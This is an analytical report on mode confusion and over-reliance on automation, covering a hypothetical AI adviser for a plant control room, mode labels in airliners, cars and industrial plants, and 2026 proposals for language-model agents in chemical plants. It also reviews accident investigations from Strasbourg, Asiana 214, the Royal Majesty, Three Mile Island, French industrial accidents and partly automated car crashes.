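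The operator still believes the adviser is in ALONE and reads the message as a report of a change already made. Nobody reduces the inflow, although the correct advice is on display for three hours. The high-level alarm at 3.5 m sounds at 16:30, and the tank overflows at 17:00.

A sign reading "AI ACTIVE" would have been accurate throughout but would not have helped. "ADVISE" would have helped an operator who looked at it and knew what it meant. "ADVISE: you must make this change", placed next to the recommendation, shows the operator's duty where the operator is already looking.

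With three modes, an operator can hold six wrong beliefs about which mode is active:

| The operator believes | Actual mode: ADVISE | Actual mode: APPROVAL | Actual mode: ALONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ADVISE** | Correct belief | The operator reduces the inflow by hand, and a colleague may then approve the same reduction | Both reduce the inflow, which falls to 26 m³ per hour |
| **APPROVAL** | The operator presses "acknowledge" and thinks that this approves the change. Nobody reduces the inflow | Correct belief | The operator is still considering a change that the adviser has already made |
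| **ALONE** | The operator ignores the recommendation. Nobody reduces the inflow | The proposal lapses. Nobody reduces the inflow | Correct belief |

All three over-reliance cases lie below the diagonal, where the operator thinks the adviser has more authority than it does. Above the diagonal, the operator and adviser usually duplicate work, which here reduces production but does not cause flooding. If the adviser phrased its change as "set the inflow to 34" instead of "reduce it by 8", making the change twice would do no harm. Such rewording would not help in the cases below the diagonal, so a designer with limited screen space should first make it obvious when the adviser is *not* going to act.

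### Existing labels

Airliners have had mode labels for decades. The flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations at the top of the main flight display, shows which modes control thrust, lateral path and vertical path. It also shows armed modes, which take over when the aircraft meets some condition, so pilots can see some of what will end the current mode. They learn the rest in training. Carsten and Martens point out that airline crews train intensively on each type of aircraft, while drivers normally get no training on a particular car. Someone who has just picked up a rental car may therefore not understand an abbreviation that would be enough for a pilot.

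The usual display for a plant control loop is a small panel with the measured value, the setpoint, the controller's output and a word or abbreviation for the mode. The panel gives the first item of a full label, and a trained operator can infer the second. The operator's duty and the conditions that end the mode are typically in procedures and configuration files.

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has a guide for reviewing control rooms called NUREG-0700. Revision 3 dates from July 2020, and the guide has since reached Revision 4. NRC staff can use it to judge a control room or a designer's style guide. It has separate sections on automation systems and on computer-based procedure systems, which guide operators through procedures on a screen. An AI adviser with the three modes above would probably fall under both, because it gives guidance in one mode and acts as automation in another.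 A reviewer would then have to check that the display shows when the adviser switches between those two modes.

UN Regulation No 157, adopted in 2020 under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. While the system is active, the car must identify the mode with a dedicated visual signal, such as a steering wheel symbol with the letter A, and give an indication that the driver can notice out of the corner of the eye. That indication must change when the car asks the driver to take over, so the driver can see that the mode is ending.

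UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, which is roughly Level 2. It distinguishes a system on standby from an active one and requires the car to show the difference. In the introduction to the original text, UNECE (2024) states that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must permanently monitor their surroundings and the system. Because this duty is the same in every case, a label under this regulation could state it in one fixed sentence. If the car also has a Level 3 mode, that sentence would be false for that mode.

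Regulation 171 keeps changing. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the Spanish edition, includes a first series of amendments, in force since 26 September 2025. A UNECE working party has since adopted a draft second series. Norway's representative welcomed its stronger provisions on driver monitoring but had reservations about what it allows for hands-off driving and for manoeuvres the car starts by itself, which he said might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. If he is right, drivers will have to rely more on labels to know whether they must supervise, because the car's behaviour will give them fewer clues.

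Carsten and Martens found that each manufacturer used its own symbols and switches for Level 2, which can mislead anyone who changes cars. They compare this with a 2016 recall of more than a million Fiat-Chrysler vehicles. The gear selector looked conventional but moved in an unfamiliar way, and drivers got out believing the car was in Park when it was not.

### Modes named after roles

Some proposals put the person's role into the name of the mode. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has proposed a set of driving modes for the public to use instead of the SAE levels. In supervised mode, for example, the car drives and a person is responsible for watching it. People can infer most of that duty from the word "supervised", but not from "Level 2".

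*Toward AI Standardization* (Huang, Lo and colleagues, 2025) proposes three named roles for AI in cars, electric scooters and remotely operated vehicles, each with its own scope of control. The Advisor gives alerts and suggestions and never controls the vehicle. The Co-Pilot adjusts steering, braking or speed, and the driver can override it at any time. The Guardian takes full control when a collision is imminent and can override the driver. Of the existing schemes, this one comes closest to modes with a defined advisory scope, because the Advisor's scope is explicit and only the other two roles can control the vehicle.

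The roles change automatically, however. If a driver ignores repeated alerts from the Advisor, or seems distracted or tired, the system may switch to Co-Pilot. When the driver is attentive again, the Co-Pilot reduces its help. Both are indirect mode changes. A driver who has just ignored several alerts is unlikely to notice a new symbol either, and one who has grown used to the Co-Pilot's help may not notice when it is reduced. Huang and colleagues recognise that drivers need to know which role is active and call for displays that show each transition, but they do not specify their design.

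Their evidence so far concerns preferences. In an online survey of 473 people about the three roles on electric scooters, ratings of usefulness and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the roles. Respondents preferred sound to visual or tactile signals. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework's effect on safety in a simulator, a laboratory or the field.

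### Language-model agents in chemical plants

Several proposals from 2026 would give plant operators' work to agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The designers set detailed limits on what the agents may do but pay much less attention to what operators know about those limits.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a plant with a reactor and a distillation column and gave an agent a short list of permitted commands. The agent could change a controller's setpoint within fixed limits, change the feed rate, start a standby pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It could not retune controllers or bypass the safety interlocks, which override its commands. *OperAItor* compares several ways of checking each command before execution, including a second language model, a 30-minute simulation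 and a set of fixed rules.

The checks matter because a permitted command can still be harmful. In one simulated fault, a drum was leaking, and an agent whose commands were checked only for format lowered the drum's level setpoint. More liquid flowed out, and the plant shut down about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 without an agent. An operator who thought this agent only gave advice would have had roughly a third of the expected time to respond and no reason to suspect the agent.

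The fixed rules also make the agent's authority depend on the state of the plant, which the software classifies as normal, upset or emergency. In an emergency, for instance, the agent may not change setpoints. These states are modes, and the plant's condition switches them without an operator's command. The software includes an operator console with an interactive plant diagram, but Vyas and Mercangöz do not describe any display of the agent's current mode. An operator who had watched the agent adjust setpoints all morning could expect it to continue after a trip, when the rules forbid it.

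Wording can cause confusion too. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model as a planner that "never holds execution authority", which makes it sound like an adviser. But another program, the validator, approves the model's proposals, and accepted actions go ahead without an operator's consent. To the operator, the combined system is acting alone. If the validator rejects too many proposals, control passes to an engineered safety fallback, which is a further mode. The paper's principles for safe integration cover the validator, a log of every decision and protection against manipulated inputs. The log would help an investigator after an accident, but none of these principles concerns what the operator sees at the time.

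In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) removes the operator from the decision. His agent may change setpoints within limits, switch on protective control loops prepared in advance, run one of four approved procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing. On a standard simulated plant, the best-performing model kept the process within its safety limits in all 39 test runs, while basic control alone failed in 15. It did so even after Alhazmi removed the checks on its actions. A simple table of rules with the same menu of actions also kept the plant within limits, so the menu probably explains much of the result.

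Alhazmi does not describe a mode display for operators, which is consistent with his aim of running without them. A real plant would still have people in the control room, and two details of the design would affect them. The agents intervened in 42 of 60 runs that needed no intervention. Only one of these interventions led to a shutdown, but the others left the plant with settings that no operator had chosen. The design also limits the agent to 12 consultations per run. After the twelfth, no agent is watching the plant, and an operator who relied on the agent would need to know that.

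### Rival remedies

Designers can also reduce over-reliance without labels, most directly by having fewer modes. With *n* modes there are n × (n − 1) ways to mistake one for another, so five modes allow 20 such mistakes, three allow six and two allow two. Removing APPROVAL from the control-room adviser would leave one over-reliance case instead of three. But operators would then have to choose between making every change by hand and letting the software act alone, and some would choose the second option because the first is tedious.

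Another approach is to make the system match what people already assume. Carsten and Martens observe that drivers expect a system that is on to work well. Yet many cars of the time let drivers switch on assistance on unsuitable roads, with the restriction stated only in the manual or a small notice. Carsten and Martens would have the car use its position or its sensors to prevent this. They consider a design most self-explanatory if drivers can switch it on only where it works properly and where they can safely attend to something else for a while. Taken literally, this would rule out Level 2, which requires constant supervision everywhere. It would also leave hardly any supervisory duty to explain to drivers.

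Banning indirect mode changes would have saved the tank in the example, because the adviser would have stayed in ALONE until the operator switched it. But an adviser that has lost its level signal cannot sensibly keep controlling the level. Designers tend to make automation fall back to a mode with less authority, which limits the damage it can do. But for over-reliance, a change to less authority is the dangerous direction, because the operator still assumes the machine has the authority it has just lost. If a fallback is unavoidable, a sound that continues until the operator acknowledges the new mode is safer than a changed word on the screen.

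A display can also show what will happen next, so that the operator doesn't have to infer it from the mode. "Level reaches 3.8 m at 17:00 if nothing changes" would alert the tank's operator whichever mode they believed was active. Alhazmi's software already computes such projections, along with the time left before each limit, but supplies them to the language model. His results suggest that the choice of quantities matters. The model corrected the product's composition in six of nine runs when it was given only the target and the measured value, and in all nine when it was also given the difference between them. People may respond differently, but it would be easy to show them the same figures. Prediction is harder on the road. Carsten and Martens note that a car can show that it has detected the lane markings and still drive out of its lane a moment later, because the display reflects only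 the present.

The remaining alternative is to monitor the person. Cars do this by checking the driver's hands or eyes and warning a driver who seems inattentive. At the time of Carsten and Martens's comparison, the first warning for hands off the wheel came after about four seconds in one car and about three minutes in another. They recommend also monitoring the eyes and penalising drivers who ignore the warnings, for example by slowing the car or locking the system for the rest of the trip. Euro NCAP (2025), which rates the safety of new cars, now scores driver monitoring and the car's response to what the monitoring detects.

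Unlike a label, monitoring can reach people who know their duty and neglect it. Its weakness is that it does not establish what the person believes. A driver who wrongly thinks the car is at Level 3 can put a hand back on the wheel to stop the warning and still think so. The control-room equivalent would be an alarm for any recommendation left unopened for ten minutes. That would have alerted the operator who ignored the adviser's message, but not one who opened it and mistook it for a report of something already done.

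## Accident reports from aircraft, ships and process plants

The case for mode labels assumes that people over-rely on automation because they are wrong about which mode it is in. Investigators can test this assumption in individual accidents if they can find out what the people at the controls believed. They often can in aviation, because airliners record both flight data and the pilots' conversation. Process plants usually record plant data but not conversation in the control room, so investigators can rarely learn as much about what the operators believed.

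### Strasbourg, 1992

The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) reconstructs the Strasbourg crash almost second by second. A single button switched the aircraft between two descent modes, vertical speed (set in feet per minute) and flight path angle (set in degrees).

During his briefing, the captain calculated that the approach needed an angle of 3.3 degrees. The airline's procedures told pilots to change to angle mode before the last turn. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993) concludes that the autopilot was almost certainly still in vertical speed mode at impact. The captain may have delayed the change because vertical speed mode made it easier to follow the controller's headings. He started the descent at 18:19:39. The aircraft settled into a descent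 of 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800 and hit a mountain 58 seconds later.

The cockpit showed the mode in three places. A small window above the button showed which pair of modes was selected. The window with the chosen number also showed the mode's initials, but they were a third the size of the digits and a pilot could read them only from directly in front. The main reference was the flight mode annunciator on the main flight display, which put a white box around any mode that had just changed for ten seconds after the change. Pilots could notice the box while looking at the centre of the display, but they could read the letters inside it only if they looked within about two degrees of them.

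The box was also a weak safeguard against this error, because a box would appear whichever descent mode came on when the aircraft left level flight. A captain who had forgotten to press the button would still see the change he expected, and could tell only from the letters that the mode was wrong.

In vertical speed mode, the window shortened 3,300 feet per minute to "33", while it showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "3.3". The two readings differed only by a decimal point, though shorter accounts of the accident wrongly suggest that they were identical. The main flight display did not show the selected number at all, although the manufacturer intended pilots to check every selection there.

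Other instruments showed that something was wrong. The vertical speed indicator should have turned amber about 20 seconds into the descent and stayed amber until impact. With 28 seconds left, the captain noticed that the aircraft was going too fast and extended the airbrakes, but he did not ask why it was speeding up. Both pilots were busy lining the aircraft up with the runway. The investigating commission took the captain's reaction as a sign that he was almost totally confident the autopilot would do what he had asked, or thought he had asked. If he was mistaken about the mode, he relied too heavily on that mistaken belief.

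The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) states that the commission could not establish with certainty why the aircraft descended so fast. The commission thought an equipment fault very improbable and considered two kinds of human error "quite probable". The captain may have failed to change the mode, either because he forgot or because he pressed an identical button nearby that switched the altitude display to metres. Or he may have meant to use vertical speed mode and dialled in the number from his briefing by habit. In the second case he knew the mode and entered the wrong value, so a better mode label would have given him no new information.

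Some later accounts omit this caution. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) repeats a summary from a research website that presents the crew's false belief about the mode as the established cause.

The pilots had 162 and 61 hours on the A320, and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. The commission also blamed poor cross-checking between the pilots. It admitted it could not prove a direct link between the cockpit layout and the accident, but it still wanted the displays changed. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) recommends showing the chosen descent value on the main display and using unambiguous units in the selection window. It also criticizes all new airliners of the time for showing modes in small letters that pilots had to look at directly and then decode.

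### San Francisco, 2013

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

*Operational Factors*, a presentation by an NTSB investigator, describes the sequence of events. The aircraft was on its final approach when the pilot flying selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. That altitude was 3,000 feet, which was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This caused the autothrottle to switch to a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled the airspeed.

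In HOLD, the thrust levers stay where the pilot leaves them and the autothrottle does not control speed. The annunciator showed HOLD, but the pilot flying believed the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft from getting too slow. In less than two minutes, the speed fell to about 103 knots, against a target of 137.

The two pilots at the controls seem to have missed the change for different reasons. The pilot flying did not call out his selection of flight level change, as good practice requires. His colleague, who was supposed to monitor him, was probably waiting for the aircraft to slow down enough to extend the flaps further, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*, an aviation news article. According to AIN, the autothrottle would also have resumed controlling the speed if the crew had switched off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, at the same time, but they never did.

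As at Strasbourg, there were signs of trouble outside the mode display. The Flight Safety Foundation points out that the thrust levers were at idle and the descent rate was too high. By the time the crew decided to abandon the landing, the aircraft could no longer climb away.

The label was accurate but badly worded for a pilot with this misunderstanding. HOLD describes what happens to the levers, but it could easily suggest that something is holding the speed. A label reading "HOLD: not controlling speed" would have addressed the mistake if someone had read it.

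The NTSB found that the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately, made mode error more likely and contributed to the accident. Other contributing factors included fatigue, poor supervision by the instructor and poor training in visual approaches. Military & Aerospace Electronics quotes the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, as saying that the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted". Asiana is therefore stronger evidence than Strasbourg of a link from mode confusion to over-reliance, because the investigators identified both.

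### Mode errors that end without a crash

Pilots also report mode errors that did no harm, and Rosenkrans collects several from a confidential NASA reporting system. In one, the first officer of a DC-9 was cleaning the cockpit with a wet wipe and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into climb. Light turbulence masked the slow climb. An alert sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet too high, and the first officer brought it back down. In another, turbulence from an aircraft ahead switched a Boeing 737 out of the mode that was turning it towards its assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control called, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

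In both incidents, something other than the cockpit's mode display revealed the error. Rosenkrans cites Boeing researchers who found that pilots missed 30 to 40% of mode changes, even though a green box highlighted each one. Most of these misses presumably cause no harm.

A single action can change several modes, as may have happened in 1979 when an Aeromexico DC-10 stalled over Luxembourg while climbing. According to the NTSB report that Rosenkrans quotes, the captain may have pulled a speed selector knob, intentionally or not, while setting a speed for the autothrottle. That would have changed the autothrottle's mode, which would have made the autopilot revert from speed-holding mode to vertical speed mode. The autopilot then kept raising the nose to maintain a climb rate that the engines could not sustain at that altitude.

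### The *Royal Majesty* and the *John S. McCain*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is probably the clearest case of an unread label. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. Within about an hour, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning (DR), estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. An alarm sounded for about a second. The receiver kept displaying a position as before, and the only visible differences were the small letters "DR" and "SOL".

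The autopilot steered by the estimated position for about 34 hours before the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. The error had grown by an average of only half a mile an hour, too slowly for anyone to notice from one reading to the next. The officers plotted the ship's position regularly, but they took it from the same receiver, so their checks did not reveal the error. They could have compared that position with the one from another navigation receiver on the bridge.

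The NTSB's 1997 report listed the watch officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge system first in its statement of probable cause. It also blamed their training, the design of the system, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. One sign was that he did not see a buoy where he expected it. The loose cable was an equipment failure, but the receiver detected it and changed mode. The officers believed the receiver was still in the old mode, so this was a case of mode confusion as well as over-reliance.

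The American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017. Before the collision, the captain saw that the helmsman was having trouble controlling both steering and speed, and ordered a second sailor at the adjacent station to take over the speed. While transferring the speed control, the crew also moved the steering to the second station without realising it. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, but the steering still worked, and the screens showed which station had it.

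The crew then became confused about the engine controls too. They had transferred control of only one of the two propeller shafts, so when the captain ordered the ship to slow down, only the port shaft slowed. This turned the destroyer further into the tanker's path. The ships collided about three minutes after the transfer, and ten sailors died.

In its 2019 report, the NTSB attributes the accident mainly to poor oversight by the Navy, which left the crew with insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The contributing factors it lists include a backup steering mode that allowed one station to take control from another unintentionally. The crew were mistaken about the mode and thought the steering had failed, but they were not relying on automation to steer. The accident therefore shows that people under pressure can overlook a status display, but it adds no evidence on over-reliance.

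### A lamp that showed a command

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened, as it should have, to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. The control system then sent the signal to close it, but the valve stuck open. A lamp on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the lamp was wired to the control signal, so it went out when the system sent the signal to close, whether or not the valve closed.

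Reactor coolant escaped for more than two hours before someone closed a second valve in the same line. Meanwhile, the operators had cut back the emergency cooling water because they took the reading on another instrument to mean that the system was too full, and part of the reactor core melted.

The operators made the same kind of error as someone who misreads AUTO on a flow controller, because they took a true signal about one thing as information about another. The valve had broken and the lamp worked as designed, so this was not mode confusion in the sense of mistaking automatic for manual. A lamp labelled "close signal sent" would have been accurate, but operators would still have needed a separate sensor to learn the valve's position.

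Britain's Health and Safety Executive found a similar mismatch after the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery, where the control system showed an outlet valve as open when it was shut. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not drain out. *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation*, published by the French Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy, reports that the two control room operators had little chance to work this out shortly before the explosion because they received 275 unprioritized alarms in 11 minutes.

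### Manual modes and bypasses in French plants

That analysis is the largest collection of plant cases considered here, covering 325 accidents up to the end of 2012 from ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents. In 275 of them, something failed in the part of the control system that processes information, which includes the operators who supervise it. In the other 50, the plant lacked automation that could have helped.

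Several accidents began when someone took automation out of service. At a deep-freezing plant in 2005, an employee who wanted to speed up de-icing switched to manual and turned off the fans that cooled the condenser. The pressure rose until a safety valve opened and released 30 kg of ammonia. He presumably knew that manual was on, since he had chosen it himself, but he misjudged the effect on the rest of the refrigeration system.

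An accident at a chemical plant in 2000 looks much more like the invented tank. A fault had cut the link between two control systems, and a specialist had postponed the repair until morning. The maintenance operator on call restarted the unit, bypassed the safety mechanisms for its hot fluid and copied the settings over in manual. An hour later, another workshop called him away for 30 minutes. When he came back, the fluid had passed 180°C, and a pipe joint then burst. Nobody was controlling the temperature, just as nobody controlled the level in the tank. But this operator had set up the manual control himself and knew the process needed attention when he left, so a sign reading MANUAL would not have given him any new information.

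A bypass can also cause damage that appears after another shift has taken over. At a refinery in 2005, operators bypassed a safety system that protected a furnace from low flow and ran the unit at very low flow for three hours. Carbon deposits built up inside the furnace tubes, and about 24 hours after the low-flow period a tube broke and started a fire. The operators had not told the next day's shift what they had done, so that shift had no reason to look for damage. The ARIA summary does not record whether the bypass was still on. If it was off by then, a display of the current mode would have been correct but would not have warned the day shift, who needed a record of the previous day's operation.

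In 2009 a power plant operator overrode the high and very high level alarms on fuel tanks to keep a transfer going. The transfer started at about 4 pm and did not stop automatically. A watchman found the overflow at 11 pm, after 22 m³ had spilled. The ministry classes this as distrust of the automation. The operator may instead have overridden the alarms for a good reason, forgotten, and later assumed that the transfer would stop by itself. The published summary does not contain enough information to decide between these explanations.

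### Cases closer to mode confusion

The best candidate for mode confusion in the collection is a 2002 accident at a chemical plant that made glyoxylic acid. Because of a programming error, bypassing the low-level alarm also bypassed the high-level alarm. A faulty flow meter then led the system to feed too much nitric acid into a reactor, which overheated and released a reddish cloud of nitrogen oxides. Anyone who knew about the first bypass would naturally have assumed that the high-level alarm still worked. Formal modellers look for this kind of unintended side effect, and an indicator showing whether each alarm was bypassed could have exposed it. The summary does not report what the operators believed, but it does report that the control room operator missed three or four other alarms over 20 minutes and so might also have missed an indicator.

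At another chemical plant in 2009, a worker saw toxic dimethyl sulphate leaking from a badly clamped connection. He sounded the siren and pressed the emergency stop button, but the safety system did not start because he released the button before the system registered it. He had good reason to think the shutdown was under way. The plant later replaced its emergency stop buttons with ones that lock in position. A locking button keeps the signal on and also acts as a simple mode label, because anyone can see whether it is in or out.

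In some incidents, operators had no display of the equipment's state. In 2012, a ship was unloading propane into two storage spheres with both of its compressors running instead of one. The control room didn't show the valves' states, and the pressure alarm was set above the relief valves' opening pressure. The relief valves opened for 30 seconds. The plant then added displays showing whether the filling valve had actually closed and whether the spraying valve had opened.

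The ministry cites a 1991 study of five French industrial control rooms that found similar gaps in the displays. Recurring faults included a lack of feedback about the results of operators' actions. Displays also failed to show the status of components under manual control, where operators need it most.

### Instrument failures that resemble mode confusion

In 2007 a chemical plant was filling a storage tank with zirconium tetrachloride, a powder that forms hydrogen chloride on contact with moisture. The weighing scale had drifted and showed 132 tonnes in a tank with room for 150. A pressure alarm went off repeatedly, but the operators trusted the scale and let the filling continue. The tank's rupture disc burst, 800 kg escaped and three employees were injured. The operators knew that the system was filling the tank, but not that the scale's reading was wrong.

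A wrong valve reading can be harder to classify. In 2009 a valve separating petrol from heating oil had not closed properly, but the control room received information that it had. Customers received 2,600 m³ of heating oil mixed with petrol, a mixture that can catch fire at much lower temperatures than heating oil should. The summary reports only that the control room's information was erroneous. If the screen showed the command to close, the problem was the same as at Three Mile Island. If a sensor on the valve sent a false signal, it was an instrument failure.

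A useful test is whether the operator would still have been wrong if every instrument had worked. The operators at the zirconium plant would have known that the tank was full if the scale had been accurate, but the operator of the invented tank would still have believed that a manual controller was in automatic, even with a perfect level gauge. The test needs care with the *Royal Majesty*, because a broken instrument caused the mode change. The officers' mistake was missing that change, which the receiver indicated correctly.

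### Why plant reports rarely mention mode confusion

The ARIA analysis does not include mode confusion in its categories of causes. The ministry attributes 173 of the 275 accidents to monitoring errors, which it sorts into errors of perception, interpretation, decision and execution. It then looks for underlying causes such as poor training, programming or interface design.

A single case of mode confusion could fall under any of the four headings. Suppose the tank in the invented example overflowed in France. An analyst could record a perception error because the operator never looked at the MAN label, or an interpretation error because the operator took the rising level for a disturbance that the controller was correcting. The operator's trust in the controller would count as overconfidence, which the ministry places under decisions. The technician's failure to switch the controller back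 would be an execution error. Each entry would be correct, but nobody searching the database for mode confusion would find the accident.

The ministry warns that ARIA summaries do not always contain accurate information on technical causes, and the summaries seldom record what operators believed, so the absence of mode confusion from them cannot show that it is rare in plants. More than half of the accidents involving the processing function happened outside normal operation, for example during maintenance or restarts. People switch modes a lot at those times, but equipment also fails more and operators are busier, so the pattern is only weak evidence of mode confusion.

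The lack of any mention of mode confusion also doesn't justify assuming that it is hidden behind the other causes. In the deep-freezing and hot-fluid accidents, the person had deliberately chosen manual mode. Perception errors account for half of the 173 monitoring failures, and nearly 80% of those errors occurred because information that operators needed was unavailable. Operators therefore lacked information in roughly 70 accidents and overlooked it in far fewer. Some of the missing information may have concerned modes, but much of it was ordinary process data such as pressures.

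Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, argues that conflicts between operators and controllers in process plants are often masked by faults and overlooked. He proposes to measure such a conflict partly by the difference between what the controller and the operator observe:

difference = sensor fault + cyberattack − human error − sabotage,

where each term is the amount by which that cause distorts the reading. For the invented tank this difference would be zero, because the controller and the operator both read the correct level. Their disagreement would appear only in what Wen calls interpretation, which he considers hard to measure because human cognition is unknown. He presents no plant accidents in support of his claim, so it remains a plausible hypothesis. Investigators could test it cheaply by asking operators which mode they thought each controller was in before showing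 them the log.

### How the labels failed

In the table, a label is anything that showed the state of a system, including lamps and buttons. "Misunderstood" means that someone probably knew what the display showed but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The table also shows which summaries do not record what people believed.

| Case | Actual state | Believed state | Duration | The label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
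| Strasbourg, 1992 | Vertical speed mode, almost certainly | Angle mode, quite probably | 58 seconds of descent | Unnoticed; the number beside it was ambiguous |
| Asiana 214, 2013 | Autothrottle in HOLD, not controlling speed | Autothrottle protecting the speed | Less than two minutes | Unnoticed, and its meaning misunderstood |
| *Royal Majesty*, 1995 | GPS receiver on dead reckoning | Receiver using satellites | About 34 hours | Unnoticed |
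| *John S. McCain*, 2017 | Steering at the adjacent station | Steering lost | About three minutes | Unnoticed |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Relief valve stuck open | Valve closed | More than two hours | Ambiguous; misunderstood |
| Hot fluid in manual, 2000 | Manual, safety mechanisms bypassed | The same | 30 minutes unattended | No label failure; the operator knew the mode |
| Nitric acid reactor, 2002 | Both level alarms bypassed | Not recorded | Not recorded | Probably absent for the second bypass |
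| Zirconium tank, 2007 | Tank overfilled, scale reading too low | Room left in the tank | Not recorded | No mode label involved; instrument failure |
| Petrol in heating oil, 2009 | Valve not properly closed | Valve closed | Not recorded | False |
| Emergency stop, 2009 | Shutdown not started | Shutdown started, presumably | Not recorded | Probably absent; the button did not lock |
| Propane spheres, 2012 | Pressure rising towards the relief setting | Not recorded | About 35 minutes | Absent |

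## Crash investigations of partly automated cars

A car with Level 2 automation can log which mode was on before a crash, and some models also record where the driver was looking. The NTSB has used such data in several investigations. The most detailed account is its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which covers two crashes in 2024 that killed three people. In every Level 2 crash it has investigated, the agency has found that over-reliance on the automation led to driver inattention or distraction.

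That finding leaves open what the drivers believed, and so whether a label could have helped them.

### Williston, 2016, and Mountain View, 2018

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers the first fatal crash of a partly automated car that the agency investigated. On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on a highway west of Williston, Florida, hit a trailer that was crossing its path. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was on. Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007* describes the inquiry by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The car's data showed that its emergency braking system neither warned the driver nor braked, and that the driver took no action. NHTSA calculated that he should have been able to see the trailer for at least seven seconds before the crash.

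The driver, who died, had set the speed at 74 mph and had not tried to control the car for at least two minutes, according to the trade magazine EHS Today (2017). The magazine also reported that he had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, or about 1% of the time. However, the NTSB explains that the 25 seconds is how long the car detected turning force on the wheel. It might not have detected a hand resting lightly there.

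The driver probably knew which mode the car was in. Autopilot had been on for much of the trip, and Popular Science's *Tesla's fatal crash can't be blamed on software errors* notes that he had recorded several videos praising it. He may still have thought that Autopilot would brake for crossing traffic, or he may have known that it might not and stopped watching anyway. The NTSB blamed both the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's over-reliance, and it criticised Autopilot's design for letting him disengage from driving for so long.

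The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) covers a Tesla that hit a crash attenuator, a cushion that protects cars from a roadside barrier, in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. The driver was playing a game on his phone while the automation was on. The NTSB calls this a clear example of intentional misuse, but a driver who wrongly thought the car needed no watching would also have chosen to play. Since he was playing a game, he probably knew the automation was on, but he may have been confused about his own role.

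### Two BlueCruise modes with different icons

Both crashes in 2024 involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that has two modes. Each mode has its own icon on the instrument panel.

| | Hands-required | Hands-free |
|---|---|---|
| **Where it works** | No restriction by type of road | Certain mapped highways |
| **What the car monitors** | Force on the steering wheel, and gaze | Gaze |
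| **Highest cruising speed** | 113 mph | 80 mph |

The car can switch between hands-free and hands-required modes by itself. For example, BlueCruise switches to hands-required if a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph. A driver who misses the change may keep their hands off the wheel, and the first warning comes after 15 seconds without force on the wheel.

The driver must watch the road in both modes, so mistaking one for the other cannot by itself explain why a driver looked away. The explanation would have to be that the driver thought the car was doing more than it does in either mode, or misunderstood the driver's role.

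A camera on the steering column monitors whether the driver is watching the road. If the driver looks away for five continuous seconds, the car gives a visual alert, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look back at the road, the alerts grow more urgent, and eventually the car brakes.

### San Antonio, February 2024

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered. The road was straight and lit, and the Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda's position for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed.

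The driver correctly told police at the scene that BlueCruise was on. The car's data also show, unusually, how he responded to changes of mode. During a ten-minute period ending five and a half minutes before the crash, BlueCruise twice switched from hands-free to hands-required, and the instrument panel told him to keep his hands on the wheel. Both times, the car detected force on the wheel within two seconds. Two prompts are limited evidence, and he may have obeyed them without thinking about modes, but he does not seem to have lost track of what the car was doing.

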